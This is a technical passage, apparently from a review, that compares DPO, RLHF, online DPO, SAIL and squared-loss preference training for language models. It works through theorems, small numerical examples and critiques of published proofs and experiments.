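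Swamy and colleagues prove one theorem about gradients, and it needs much stronger conditions than a result about the best policy. It concerns SPIN, which trains on pairs where the winner is a human demonstration and the loser is a fresh sample from the model. If a linear loss replaces the logistic one, the gradient is minus the demonstration's score plus the score of the model's sample. The second score averages to zero, so the expected gradient equals that of ordinary imitation of the demonstrations at every policy. With the logistic loss, the weight βσ(−m) varies with the sampled response, so the model's score term no longer averages to zero.

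### A dataset without C

Suppose the stored data contain only comparisons of A with B, and A won them all. Any policy that makes A twice as likely as B has a margin of log 2 and a loss of −log(2/3) = 0.405.

| | Policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Policy (0.06, 0.03, 0.91) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO loss | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Offline step on the logits | (0.333, −0.333, 0) | (0.333, −0.333, 0) |
| Online step on the logits | (−0.013, 0.020, −0.007) | (0.089, 0.043, −0.132) |
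| Expected reward | 0.65 | −0.835 |
| J | 0.449 | −1.574 |

The online row uses Bradley–Terry labels on pairs from the current policy. The first policy is within 0.01 of the highest possible J, which is 0.456, and the second is far below the reference, which has a J of 0.167. The offline loss and its gradient are the same for both policies. The weight σ(−log 2) in the DPO gradient is one third for both. With respect to the logits, the scores of A and B are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each minus the policy's probabilities. The DPO gradient subtracts one score from the other, so the probabilities cancel and leave (1, −1, 0), and the logit of C never receives an update.

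*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response outside the data. In this example, C's logit stays the same, but its probability changes because the probabilities must sum to one. A step of size 1 from the first policy lowers C from 0.100 to 0.087. The same kind of step from a policy of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) raises C to 0.149, because B loses more probability than A gains. A bad response can therefore become more likely even if it appears in no comparison.

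This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem. If the stored pairs have Bradley–Terry labels in which A beats B 62% of the time, every policy that makes A 1.65 times as likely as B minimises the offline loss, whatever probability it gives C. RLHF also leaves C unconstrained. A reward model that scores the three responses 1, 0.5 and 5 fits the comparisons perfectly, and the best policy for that reward model produces C 97% of the time. The offline loss and RLHF have the same set of optima, as the theorem requires, but that set includes terrible policies. The starting point, the optimiser and any further limits on the reward model determine which optimum a training run reaches. Fresh human labels would rule out the policies that favour C, since annotators would soon see C and reject it, but the theorem's version of online training doesn't include any.

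### Why DPO can have more solutions than RLHF

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the solutions of RLHF are a proper subset of the solutions of DPO, which looks like the opposite result. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF traditionally uses. One half of the proof follows the DPO derivation. Each RLHF solution is the best policy for some reward model that fits the data, so its margins equal that model's reward differences, and its DPO loss is also minimal.

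For the other half, they give a counterexample with a reference of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second. The DPO loss reaches its lower limit when the second response has probability zero, so (0.1, 0, 0.9) is a solution. RLHF can't return that policy because its solutions are proportional to the reference, which gives the third response probability zero. Zeng and colleagues describe the difference as a dropped constraint, since the DPO derivation starts from policies that are optimal for some reward but its last step allows any policy.

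The counterexample works only if the reference gives some response exactly zero probability, which a softmax model never does. With a uniform reference and unrestricted rewards, the constraint excludes nothing, because every policy with full support is the best policy for some reward. The two solution sets are then equal, which agrees with Swamy and colleagues.

In practice, the containment is strict because reward models have limited outputs. Suppose the reward model in the example must keep its scores between −1 and 1 and still fit the comparisons of A with B. C's probability is highest when the model scores C at 1, A at −0.5 and B at −1. The best policy for those scores gives C a probability of 0.74, while the offline DPO loss allows any probability below 1.

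Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the dataset covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also gave uncovered responses rewards that were too high, but the KL penalty, which PPO computes on the policy's own samples, kept their probabilities low.

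### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalize this difference in a theorem in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that the stored responses come from the reference policy and define global coverage by a constant C_glo, the largest value that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) can take for any policy π and any response. Let ε be the average squared error of the policy's implied reward on the stored distribution. If C_glo is finite, a DPO policy falls short of the best J by at most a constant times C_glo·√ε. The factor C_glo appears because ε measures the reward error only on the stored distribution, and the proof has to convert it into an error on the responses that the trained policy would write.

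Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee, even if it learns the rewards of the covered responses almost perfectly. The proof again uses three responses and a reference that gives the third no probability. Suppose β = 0.1 and the implied reward is 0.01 too low on each covered response. Each covered response then gets e^(−0.1), or 0.905, times its probability under the best policy, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. This makes the KL divergence infinite, so J is minus infinity. For a real softmax model, the drop in J is finite but can still be large. Song and colleagues also prove that IPO has no guarantee without global coverage.

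The guarantee for RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's scores are between −R and R, the RLHF policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference, so policies outside that range don't matter. The shortfall is then at most a constant times C_local·√ε, where C_local is the largest ratio within the range.

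With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible 50-token responses. At least one of them has a reference probability of 10^(−250) or less, so C_glo is at least 10^250. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the exact RLHF optimum never makes a response more than e^20 (about 500 million) times as likely as the reference does. That factor is still too large for the bound to be useful in practice, but it doesn't grow with the number of possible responses.

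Song and colleagues acknowledge that the separation depends on the limit on the reward model. If the learned reward of an uncovered response could grow without bound, RLHF would fail as DPO does. They defend the limit by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. Their theorem therefore makes a different assumption about rewards from that of Swamy and colleagues, who let the reward class contain every log-probability the policy class can produce, however extreme.

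A better offline loss can't fully remove the dependence on coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that every purely offline method has a worst-case lower bound that depends on coverage. Online training, however, can improve its coverage as it proceeds.

Unlabelled samples from the policy can prevent the worst failures. Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the offline DPO loss. The penalty is estimated, with the correct gradient, from fresh responses generated by the current policy. In summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference was 49, compared with 69 for DPO.

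In the three-response example, a very small penalty of this kind would select the policy closest to the reference among all those that fit the comparisons of A with B. That policy gives C a probability of 0.34 and has a J of 0.175, barely above the reference's 0.167. The penalty prevents the collapse onto C, but it provides no evidence that C is a bad response.

### Raising one response or lowering both

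Compared with the uniform reference, the first policy in the table has its margin of log 2 because A rose, and the second because B fell further than A. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how gradient descent can produce either outcome. Let g_w and g_l be the scores of the winner and the loser, and let k be the step size times βσ(−m). To first order, one DPO step on a pair changes the two log-probabilities by

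Δ log π(y_w|x) ≈ k ( ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ ),

Δ log π(y_l|x) ≈ k ( ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖² ).

The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ measures how much a step that raises one response's log-probability also raises the other's. Yuan and colleagues call its effect gradient entanglement. Suppose ‖g_w‖² = 1 and ‖g_l‖² = 4. If the inner product is 0.5, the winner rises by 0.5k and the loser falls by 3.5k, as intended. If it is 1.5, both fall, the winner by 0.5k and the loser by 2.5k. If the two norms are swapped and the inner product stays at 1.5, both rise, the winner by 2.5k and the loser by 0.5k. In all three cases the margin grows, so the loss falls.

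When every response has its own logit, training on a single pair always raises the winner's log-probability, by k times 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), and lowers the loser's. Entanglement needs shared parameters, which every language model has. Yuan and colleagues show in synthetic settings that the inner product of the two log-probabilities' gradients grows as the responses have more tokens in common. They also observe that the loser's gradient often has the larger norm, which leads both log-probabilities to fall. When they trained on the Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities tended to fall for Llama-3 8B and to rise for Mistral 7B. A rise in the loser's log-probability is a safety problem if the rejected responses are harmful.

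Song and colleagues point out that lowering the probability of both responses in a pair isn't always a mistake. Suppose the reward of a response equals its politeness, responses A, B and C have politeness 1, 0 and 3, and the policy's logits are θ times politeness. Comparisons of A with B are enough to find θ = 1. The policy then gives C a probability of 0.84, while A falls from 0.33 to 0.11 and B from 0.33 to 0.04. The lost probability goes to C, the best response, even though C isn't in the dataset. If C were polite but wrong, with a true reward of −1, training on the same data would still give it 0.84. The offline loss is the same in both cases, so whether the extrapolation helps depends on whether the model's features match what people value.

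### When the model can't represent the best policy

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, study the equivalence without assuming that models can represent every policy, since real models can't. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, so any remaining difference comes from what the models can represent. They judge each method by J.

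| Best policy in the policy class? | True reward in the reward class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| No | Yes | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, sometimes strictly better |
| Yes | No | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, sometimes strictly better |
| No | No, and the two classes are equivalent | RLHF and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |

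In the last row, RLHF and offline DPO still have the same optimum, as in the theorem of Swamy and colleagues, but online DPO with fresh labels has a different one. A one-parameter policy illustrates this. Let the logits of A, B and C be 2θ, θ and 0, and let their true rewards be 4, 0 and 2, with β = 1 and a uniform reference. The policy always ranks B between the other two, although B is the worst, so no θ fits the true rewards. With pairs from the reference, offline DPO reaches θ = 0.63, where A has a probability of 0.55 and J is 2.39. RLHF with a reward model of the same form also reaches 0.63. Online DPO reaches θ = 3.68, where A has a probability of 0.97 and J is 2.92. J is highest at θ = 3.74.

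The comparison of B with C causes the difference. People prefer C, so this comparison pulls θ down, and it appears in the stored data as often as any other. As θ rises, the online policy stops writing C, and the comparison nearly disappears from the online data. A model that can't fit everything does better if it fits the responses it writes.

Fresh samples don't always help, however. Shi and colleagues prove that when the reward class is adequate and the policy class isn't, online DPO can end at the same policy as offline DPO, with a lower J than RLHF. Another small case, with four responses, shows why. The rewards are 0 for A, 1.1 for B and C, and −10 for D, which is harmful. The policy's only parameter, θ, is the logit of A, and the other three logits are fixed at zero. A loses to B and to C 75% of the time and almost always beats D, so it wins half of its comparisons on average. The DPO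 gradient is therefore zero at θ = 0, and the policy keeps producing D 25% of the time. This is true for any sampler that draws B, C and D equally often, including the current policy and PILAF, a sampler designed to bring online DPO closer to J.

RLHF with the true reward ends at θ = 2.60, where D has a probability of 0.06, and J rises from −1.95 to −1.19. The DPO loss depends on how often A wins, which can't exceed 100% however bad the alternative is. J also depends on how much better A is than D. If the policy could lower D's probability separately, both methods would lower it and the conflict would disappear.

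Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. RLHF beat DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, but DPO beat RLHF when they trained the whole policy and used a weak reward model.

### The same class with limited data

The equivalence theorem holds for any dataset, but only if each method finds the exact optimum of its loss on that dataset. In practice, many functions fit the data about equally well, and training a reward model may produce a different one from training a policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also reports experiments designed to match the theorem's assumptions, in which 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models were trained to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and used the same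 human comparisons. For online DPO, the reward model ranked 25 sampled summaries per prompt, and the policy was trained on the best and the worst.

GPT-4o preferred the offline DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time, and the online model's 56.1%, after both models had trained for the same number of gradient steps. A second pass over the stored data raised offline DPO only to 52.2%. The online pairs were also more extreme, because each contained the best and worst of 25 responses, so the gap may not be due entirely to where the responses came from. But the theorem predicts no gap, and the online run used no additional human labels.

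Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to summaries being easier to judge than to write. A network needs less data to learn a simple reward function than a complicated policy, even if it could represent both. On held-out comparisons, the separate reward model gave the human labels an average likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for the reward implied by DPO. When the researchers limited summaries to two words, which should make judging and writing about equally hard, the advantage of a further online round shrank to about one percentage point.

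Shi and colleagues prove a related result for a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons, the error is about k·log(d)/n for a method that searches for a sparse reward, but at least about d/n for any estimator of the DPO policy once n is large. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, that is roughly 70/n against 1,000/n, ignoring constants. DPO loses the sparsity because the probability of the first token depends on the rewards of everything that might follow it. Searching for the sparse reward takes a lot of computation, and the error guaranteed for the efficient version shrinks only as 1/√n.

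### How low loss, coverage and curvature combine

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) bounds how far a policy trained offline can be from the best policy when its loss is within ε of the minimum. The bound depends on curvature and coverage. Curvature is a constant c for how steeply the loss rises around the optimum, and it limits the average squared error of the policy's log-ratio differences on the stored pairs to at most ε/c. Coverage is here a constant C that limits how much larger the squared error can be on the best policy's responses than on the stored ones. Up to a further constant, the KL divergence from the best policy to the trained one is then at most √(Cε/c).

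The theorem assumes that log-probabilities are bounded and that one policy in the class gives the best possible prediction for every pair (realisability). For DPO with Bradley–Terry labels, that policy is the one with the highest J.

IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but DPO's logistic loss flattens as the margin grows. Its second derivative is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.018 at 4 and 0.00005 at 10. An excess DPO loss of 0.001 on a pair therefore means that the margin is within about 0.09 of the correct value if that value is zero, but only within about 0.33 if it is 4. In a small study on summarisation, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss outperformed the logistic one, which is consistent with the bound.

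A loss's curvature can't make up for missing coverage. In the example where every response has its own logit and the data compare only A with B, the error on response C can be anything while the error on the stored pairs is zero. The coverage constant C is therefore infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing for any loss. The politeness example has the same data, but an error in θ affects all three responses in known proportions, so the constant is about 21 and the bound does give a guarantee.

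## The part of the gradient that comes from the model's own sampling

The gradient of the self-sampled loss has a term for how θ affects which responses the policy writes. Online DPO leaves this term out, but SAIL, the method of Ding and colleagues, includes it. Including the term gives the correct gradient of the self-sampled loss, but the policy that minimises that loss isn't the one that maximises J.

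Let F = log σ(m) be the log-likelihood of a label. The self-sampled loss is minus the average of F over the policy's own pairs, so minimising the loss means maximising the average. For one prompt, the average is a sum in which each labelled pair contributes

(probability of drawing the pair) × (probability of the label) × F.

The first and third factors depend on θ. The second depends only on the annotators. The product rule therefore gives a gradient of T1 + T2, where

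T1 = E[ F · (score of y_w + score of y_l) ],

T2 = E[ ∇F ] = E[ βσ(−m) · (score of y_w − score of y_l) ].

T2 is the usual DPO step on fresh pairs. T1 comes from differentiating the first factor. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the score, and the scores of two independent draws add.

F is never positive, so on any single pair T1 lowers the probability of both responses, including the winner. But the scores average to zero, so adding a constant to F would not change the average of T1, which depends only on how F varies across pairs. On average, T1 raises the probability of responses that occur in pairs with well-predicted labels and lowers the probability of the rest.

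As with the KL estimators, differentiating the loss on sampled pairs gives only T2, so a trainer has to add T1 separately, for example with a factor like Zhang and Ba's. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* gives the same decomposition for ranked lists of K responses, with K scores in T1. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* also starts from SAIL's loss, but uses the worst value of that loss over label probabilities close to the annotators' own.

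### From two levels to one

Ding and colleagues arrive at the self-sampled loss from RLHF with a reward model. In online RLHF, the reward model determines the policy, the policy writes the responses, and the labels on those responses train the reward model. They express this circle as a problem with two levels:

- Upper level: choose the reward r that best predicts the labels on pairs drawn from π_r.
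- Lower level: π_r is the policy that maximises expected reward under r minus the KL penalty.

Most online methods alternate between the levels and treat the sampled pairs as fixed when they fit r. Ding and colleagues say this causes a distribution shift that leads to worse policies. Solving the problem directly takes a lot of computation, because the upper-level gradient requires the derivative of the best policy with respect to the reward. That derivative involves second derivatives of the lower-level objective and the inverse of a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters.

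The DPO derivation removes the difficulty by expressing any reward in terms of its best policy. Substituting that expression into the upper level automatically satisfies the lower level, because π_r now represents both the reward and its best policy. This leaves π_r as the only unknown, and the objective is the self-sampled loss.

The substitution needs a policy class that contains the best policy for every reward under consideration. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, object that this amounts to assuming a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable probability for every response, and that neural networks aren't tabular. Their algorithm keeps the two levels and avoids the computationally demanding derivative by comparing gradients at two policies, one that is best for the current reward and one that also takes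 the upper-level objective into account.

### Why the gradients agree at the start

When the policy equals the reference, every margin is zero, so F is −log 2 for every pair. T1 is then −log 2 times the average sum of the two responses' scores. That sum doesn't depend on which response is labeled the winner, and each response is drawn from the policy, so each score averages to zero and T1 = 0.

At the start of training, the full gradient is T2 alone. Self-sampled training therefore takes the same first step, on average, as training with a frozen sampler or offline training on pairs drawn from the reference and labeled by the same annotators.

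The argument also applies to samplers other than the policy itself. The probabilities of any sampling distribution sum to one, so changing the distribution can't change the average of a constant. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a version of online DPO that resets the reference to the current policy before every update and draws pairs either directly or by a best-of-K rule. T1 is zero at every update, but the reset also removes the fixed reference from the objective, so the result no longer applies to J.

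With a fixed reference, the gradients start to differ as the policy moves away from it. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, the reference is uniform, β = 1, and annotators prefer A 80% of the time. θ is the log-odds of A under the policy, so the margin of a pair that A wins is also θ. The best policy under J gives A a probability of 0.8. The table shows the expected gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to θ, including pairs of identical responses. A positive number means that training makes A more likely.

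| Probability of A | Offline gradient | T2 | T1 | T1 + T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.350 | 0.126 | −0.168 | −0.042 |
| 0.5 (the reference) | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.096 | −0.010 | 0.086 |
| 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.042 | −0.028 | 0.014 |
| 0.8 (the best policy by J) | 0 | 0 | −0.037 | −0.037 |

The offline gradient and T2 differ in size, but they have the same sign everywhere and are both zero at 0.8. Including T1 makes the gradient negative at 0.8, so a policy at the optimum of J moves away from it.

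### What the extra term rewards

In this example, the average log-likelihood can be written as

−log 2 + (chance that the two responses differ) × (log 2 − loss on a pair that differs).

At the best policy by J, a pair of A and B has a loss of 0.500, the minimum for 80–20 labels. But 68% of that policy's pairs contain two identical responses, and these always have a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training can't lower the loss on either kind of pair, but it can lower the average by sampling B more often, which makes mixed pairs more common. The average loss falls from 0.631 at the best policy by J to its minimum of 0.622 when A has a probability of 0.722.

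In the two-level problem, the fitted reward is wrong even with unlimited labels. The true reward gap is log 4, or 1.386, but the gap that solves the problem is 0.953. The corresponding reward model predicts that annotators choose A 72% of the time, when they actually choose it 80% of the time. The error arises because the upper level scores a reward on data that the same reward selects. Gaur and colleagues' objection doesn't explain it, because the policy in the example is tabular and the reduction is exact. Ding and colleagues describe their procedure as converging to the ground truth, but it doesn't in this example.

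The reduction in J is small for β = 1, at 0.899 against 0.916, but much larger for the values of β that developers normally use. With β = 0.1 and the same annotators, the best policy by J writes B about once in a million responses. The policy that minimizes the self-sampled loss gives A a probability of 0.815 and achieves only two thirds of the possible improvement in J over the reference. When β is small, the policy has to change a lot before the margin grows much, and by then most of its pairs consist of two identical responses.

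Discarding pairs of identical responses, which are rare when responses are long, makes T1 vanish in the two-response case because only one kind of pair is left. T1 remains in the earlier case of three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0.5 and −1. At the best policy for that case, (0.574, 0.348, 0.078), T2 is zero and T1 changes the logits in the direction (−0.020, −0.013, 0.033) with identical pairs and (−0.012, −0.038, 0.050) without them. Both directions make C, the worst response, more likely, because the self-sampled loss falls when more of the comparisons are easy to predict. Annotators prefer B to A 38% of the time, so those labels are hard to predict, but they rarely prefer C to either.

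The top row of the earlier table shows a worse failure. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.1 ranks the worse response, B, above A, and its loss on mixed pairs is 1.863. T2 corrects the error by making A more likely. T1 lowers the average loss by making mixed pairs rarer, and because the policy already favours B, it does this by making B even more likely. When the probability of A is below about 0.14, T1 outweighs T2 and training moves towards a policy that writes only B. The pairs would then all be identical, so no label could show the error. A run that starts at the uniform reference would not get there by exact gradient steps, but a model that answers many prompts with shared parameters might be pushed there by updates on other prompts.

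Differentiating through the sampler can be right when the goal is to minimise the loss on the data that the model brings about, as in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). *Performative Prediction* distinguishes the optimum of this self-sampled loss from a stable point, where training on the frozen-sampler loss comes to rest. *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives an example in which the stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. In preference training, however, the goal is to maximise J, and the loss on the labels is used only to find the policy.

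### The case for the term, and the results

Ding and colleagues give two arguments for T1. The first is distribution shift, but the frozen-sampler gradient is zero at the policy that is best under J even without T1. The second is that T1 makes the two sampled responses as different as possible, which they regard as efficient exploration.

The examples above partly support the second argument, since T1 does keep the policy more varied. Variety has some value while the annotators' preferences are still unknown, because a policy that writes only one response learns nothing about the others. But exploration usually favours comparisons with uncertain outcomes, while T1 favours those the model already predicts well. T1 also keeps pushing the policy towards variety as the model learns, even though the need to explore fades.

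Their experiments test three versions of SAIL, each of which mixes new data into ordinary DPO training:

- SAIL-DDP keeps the stored responses but lets the policy relabel some of them. It doesn't use T1. It adds a third term, T3, because the labels now depend on θ as well.
- SAIL-DPP mixes in fresh responses that the policy both writes and labels, and adds T1 and T3.
- SAIL-DPR mixes in fresh responses labelled by a separate reward model, and adds T1.

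They first used the methods to tune Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model, with 10,000 prompts about helpfulness and safety. Win rates were higher than offline DPO's by 3.9% for DDP, 11.6% for DPP and 11.4% for DPR, while training took 12%, 86% and 189% longer, respectively. They then trained two larger models on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, and had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

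| Method | Win rate, Phi-3 (3.8B) | Win rate, Llama-3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| SAIL-DDP | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3% | 47.2% |

Both versions with fresh responses beat offline DPO on both models. The pattern is weaker on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, where DPR raised Llama-3's average from 8.05 to 8.61 but lowered Phi-3's from 8.44 to 8.37.

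These gains are evidence that fresh data helps, but they provide little evidence about T1, because DPP and DPR differ from the baseline in their responses, labels and gradient all at once. Isolating T1 would require comparing two runs with the same fresh responses and labels, only one of which includes the term. In the tuning runs, the best weight on the added terms was only 0.2 or 0.3, and for DPP a weight above 0.4 could make training unstable.

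The demonstration code in the paper's appendix doesn't compute T1. In a loss to be minimised, T1 should add −F, a positive number, to the derivative with respect to each response's log-probability. The code instead subtracts F divided by the log-probability. F and the log-probability are both negative, so the code subtracts a positive number where it should add one. This makes the sampled responses more likely, whereas T1 would make them less likely. The code's term is also far smaller for long responses. If the experiments used this code, their results are not evidence about T1.

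Vibhu Agrawal, who developed SAIL with Ding and colleagues, ran smaller tests that come closer to isolating the sampling term, T1. Agrawal trained GPT-2 in rounds, on preference pairs built from its outputs in the previous round, and used the gradient λT1 + T2. DPO and SAIL each generated two responses per prompt. SAIL scored higher than DPO at writing positive film reviews, with λ at about 0.3, and at answering questions, with λ at about 0.1. A third method, which Agrawal calls an approximation of SAIL, leaves out T1 and generates ten responses, then trains on the best and the worst. This also produces very different pairs, without changing the loss.

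A small λ limits both the harm and any benefit. In the 80% example with β = 1, the resting point moves from 0.8 to 0.769 with λ = 0.3, and to 0.722 with the full term.

### The convergence analysis

Ding and colleagues didn't prove that gradient ascent on their objective reaches its global maximum. Wu and colleagues set out to prove this for log-linear (last-layer) policies, π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ is a fixed feature vector with norm at most 1. They also keep θ within a set distance of its starting value θ₀, and assume that moving θ in any direction noticeably changes the policy.

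Their first theorem is that the objective is strongly concave where β times the distance from θ₀ is below 0.174. They present this as a limitation of SAIL, because a policy soon leaves such a small region. The 80% example shows that the objective isn't always strongly concave even there. The slope of a strongly concave function must fall as θ rises. With β = 0.1, the slope in the example rises from 0.0058 at log-odds of −1.1 to 0.0084 at −0.9, although β times the distance is at most 0.11 over this range.

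The proof drops a minus sign. It splits the second derivative into four parts and bounds each of them. The part containing the curvature of log π_θ counts against concavity, as noted in the paper's outline, but the final bound counts it in favour. With the sign restored, the same steps don't establish concavity anywhere. A smaller threshold wouldn't make the theorem true either, because the objective curves upwards at the starting point when the reference gives A a probability of 0.3 and β is 0.1.

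To fix this, they subtract a multiple of the reversed KL, γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), from the objective. For this class of policies, the second derivative of the reversed KL is the covariance of the features, which is positive in every direction under their assumptions. A large enough γ therefore outweighs any upward curvature in the rest of the objective. This idea still holds despite the sign error.

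The regularised objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, so the squared length of its gradient is at least proportional to the gap between its current value and its best value. Training therefore can't stall far from the optimum, and stochastic gradient ascent gets within ε of the best value using roughly (1/ε)·log(1/ε) sampled comparisons. Without the penalty, the paper proves only that about 1/ε² comparisons are enough to find a point where the squared gradient is below ε, and the objective's value at that point may still be far from the best.

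Three things limit what the guarantee is worth for J.

The corrected proof requires γ to be at least 2, no matter how small the allowed region is, whereas the published condition accepts any positive γ close to the start. In the 80% example with β = 1, setting γ = 2 would keep the probability of A at 0.56, barely above the reference. A smaller γ may be enough for a particular model, but the theorem wouldn't cover that case.

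The theorem also assumes that the sampled gradient is correct on average for the whole objective, including T1. The published algorithm samples pairs, computes the DPO log-likelihood on them and differentiates it, which gives only T2 and the penalty's gradient. At the best policy in the 80% example, T2 averages zero, but the assumption requires an average of −0.037. An implementation that follows the published algorithm therefore runs online DPO with an extra penalty, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover it because the theorem assumes a different gradient.

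Finally, it reaches the optimum of the self-sampled objective with a penalty. Wu and colleagues show that the penalty moves the optimum by at most a multiple of γ, but they measure from the self-sampled optimum without the penalty, which is 0.722 in the example, not 0.8. The penalty pulls the policy further towards the reference, and with γ = 0.1 the probability of A settles at 0.692.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the penalty seems to help. On the safety dataset, Qwen's win rate against the preferred responses was 26% with DPO, 29% with SAIL and 43% with SAIL plus the penalty. On UltraFeedback, the corresponding rates were 22%, 23% and 34% for Llama-3 and 11%, 15% and 30% for Phi-3, although Phi-3's average GPT-4 score was slightly better without the penalty. SAIL alone beat DPO by one to four points, far less than Ding and colleagues reported for the versions with fresh responses.

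Those runs used a fine-tuning method that the theory doesn't cover, so Wu and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback comparison, training only the last layer. The best win rates with the penalty were 4% for Qwen, 23% for Phi-3 and 13% for Llama-3, compared with 1%, 16% and 5% for plain SAIL. They tried values of γ from 0.001 to 0.1, all far below what the corrected theorem requires.

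## Losses whose gradient does match the online objective

At least one loss on pairs of responses has exactly the gradient of J, apart from a constant factor, at every policy. It leaves out the sampling term that SAIL adds, and it uses a square in place of DPO's logistic function. Draw two responses, y and y′, independently from the current policy. Let m be the margin of y over y′, in the order drawn, and let Δr = r(y) − r(y′) be the difference between their true rewards. The loss is half the average squared gap between the two, with the sampler frozen:

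L_sq(θ) = ½ E[ (m − Δr)² ].

Shi and colleagues derive the identity

∇L_sq(θ) = −2β ∇J(π_θ).

A gradient descent step on this loss is therefore a gradient ascent step on J, 2β times as long.

### The derivation

Let g(y) = r(y) − β log π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the reward of a response minus its share of the KL penalty. J is the average of g over the policy's responses.

1. The gap between reward difference and margin is a difference of two g's: Δr − m = g(y) − g(y′).

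2. With the sampler frozen, θ affects the loss only through the margin, whose gradient is β times the score of y minus the score of y′. So ∇L_sq = −β E[ (g(y) − g(y′)) · (score of y − score of y′) ].

3. Multiplying out gives four products. Two of them pair the g of one response with the score of the other. These average to zero, because the draws are independent and the score averages to zero under the policy. The other two are equal, which leaves −2β E[ g(y) · score of y ].

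4. The gradient of J is E[ g(y) · score of y ]. Differentiating g itself adds only −β times the average score, which is zero.

This can be checked in a case where two responses with rewards 1 and 0 are equally likely, the policy equals the reference, and β = 1. Every margin is then zero. Half of all pairs contain two different responses, and the squared gap on those pairs is 1, so the loss is ½ × ½ = 0.25. J is 0.5. With respect to the log-odds of the better response, the gradient of J is 0.25 and the gradient of the loss is −0.5, as the identity requires.

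The values 0.25 and 0.5 have no reason to be close, because L_sq is the variance of g and J is its mean. Adding 10 to both rewards raises J by 10 but doesn't change the loss. At the best policy the loss is always zero, while J is 0.620 in this example. The oscillating loss and the KL estimators are examples where close or equal values don't imply equal gradients. Here the gradients match up to a known factor even though the values differ, so different values don't rule out matching gradients either.

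Freezing the sampler is essential. Suppose the policy in the example gives the better response a probability of 0.1. The gradient of J is then 0.288, and the frozen gradient of the loss is −0.575. Differentiating through the sampler as well would add 0.736, for a total of 0.160. Gradient descent would then make the better response even less likely, as it can with the self-sampled loss.

### How stored pairs can reverse the step

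The third step of the derivation fails when the pairs don't come from the current policy, because the score averages to zero only under that policy. In the example below, the policy is at the start of training and equals its reference, and β = 1. It generates responses A, B and C, whose rewards are 1, 0 and −1, with probabilities 0.38, 0.60 and 0.02. The stored pairs come from another model, which generates the same responses with probabilities 0.02, 0.60 and 0.38. The table shows a gradient descent step on the squared loss, with a separate logit for each response.

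| Source of the pairs | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit | Change in C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.486 | −0.432 | −0.054 |
| Stored data | 0.054 | 0.432 | −0.486 |

Most of the policy's own mixed pairs compare B with the better response A, while most of the stored mixed pairs compare it with the worse response C. Taking a tenth of the step from the policy's own pairs raises J from 0.360 to 0.381. Taking a tenth of the step from the stored pairs lowers J to 0.353, even though both steps use the same loss formula, policy and true rewards, and the stored data contain all three responses.

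Both versions of the loss are zero at the best policy, which gives B a probability of 0.37. The stored version is also convex in the logits, so a long enough run would reach that policy, though it would first move B's probability in the wrong direction.

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) traces the same difference to a baseline. In a closely related loss, the gradient weights each response's score by its g minus the average g of the data. Subtracting that average changes only the noise when the samples come from the policy itself, but it changes the expected gradient when they come from elsewhere. In the example, B's g of 0 is below the policy's average of 0.36 but above the stored data's average of −0.36.

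### Online IPO and self-play

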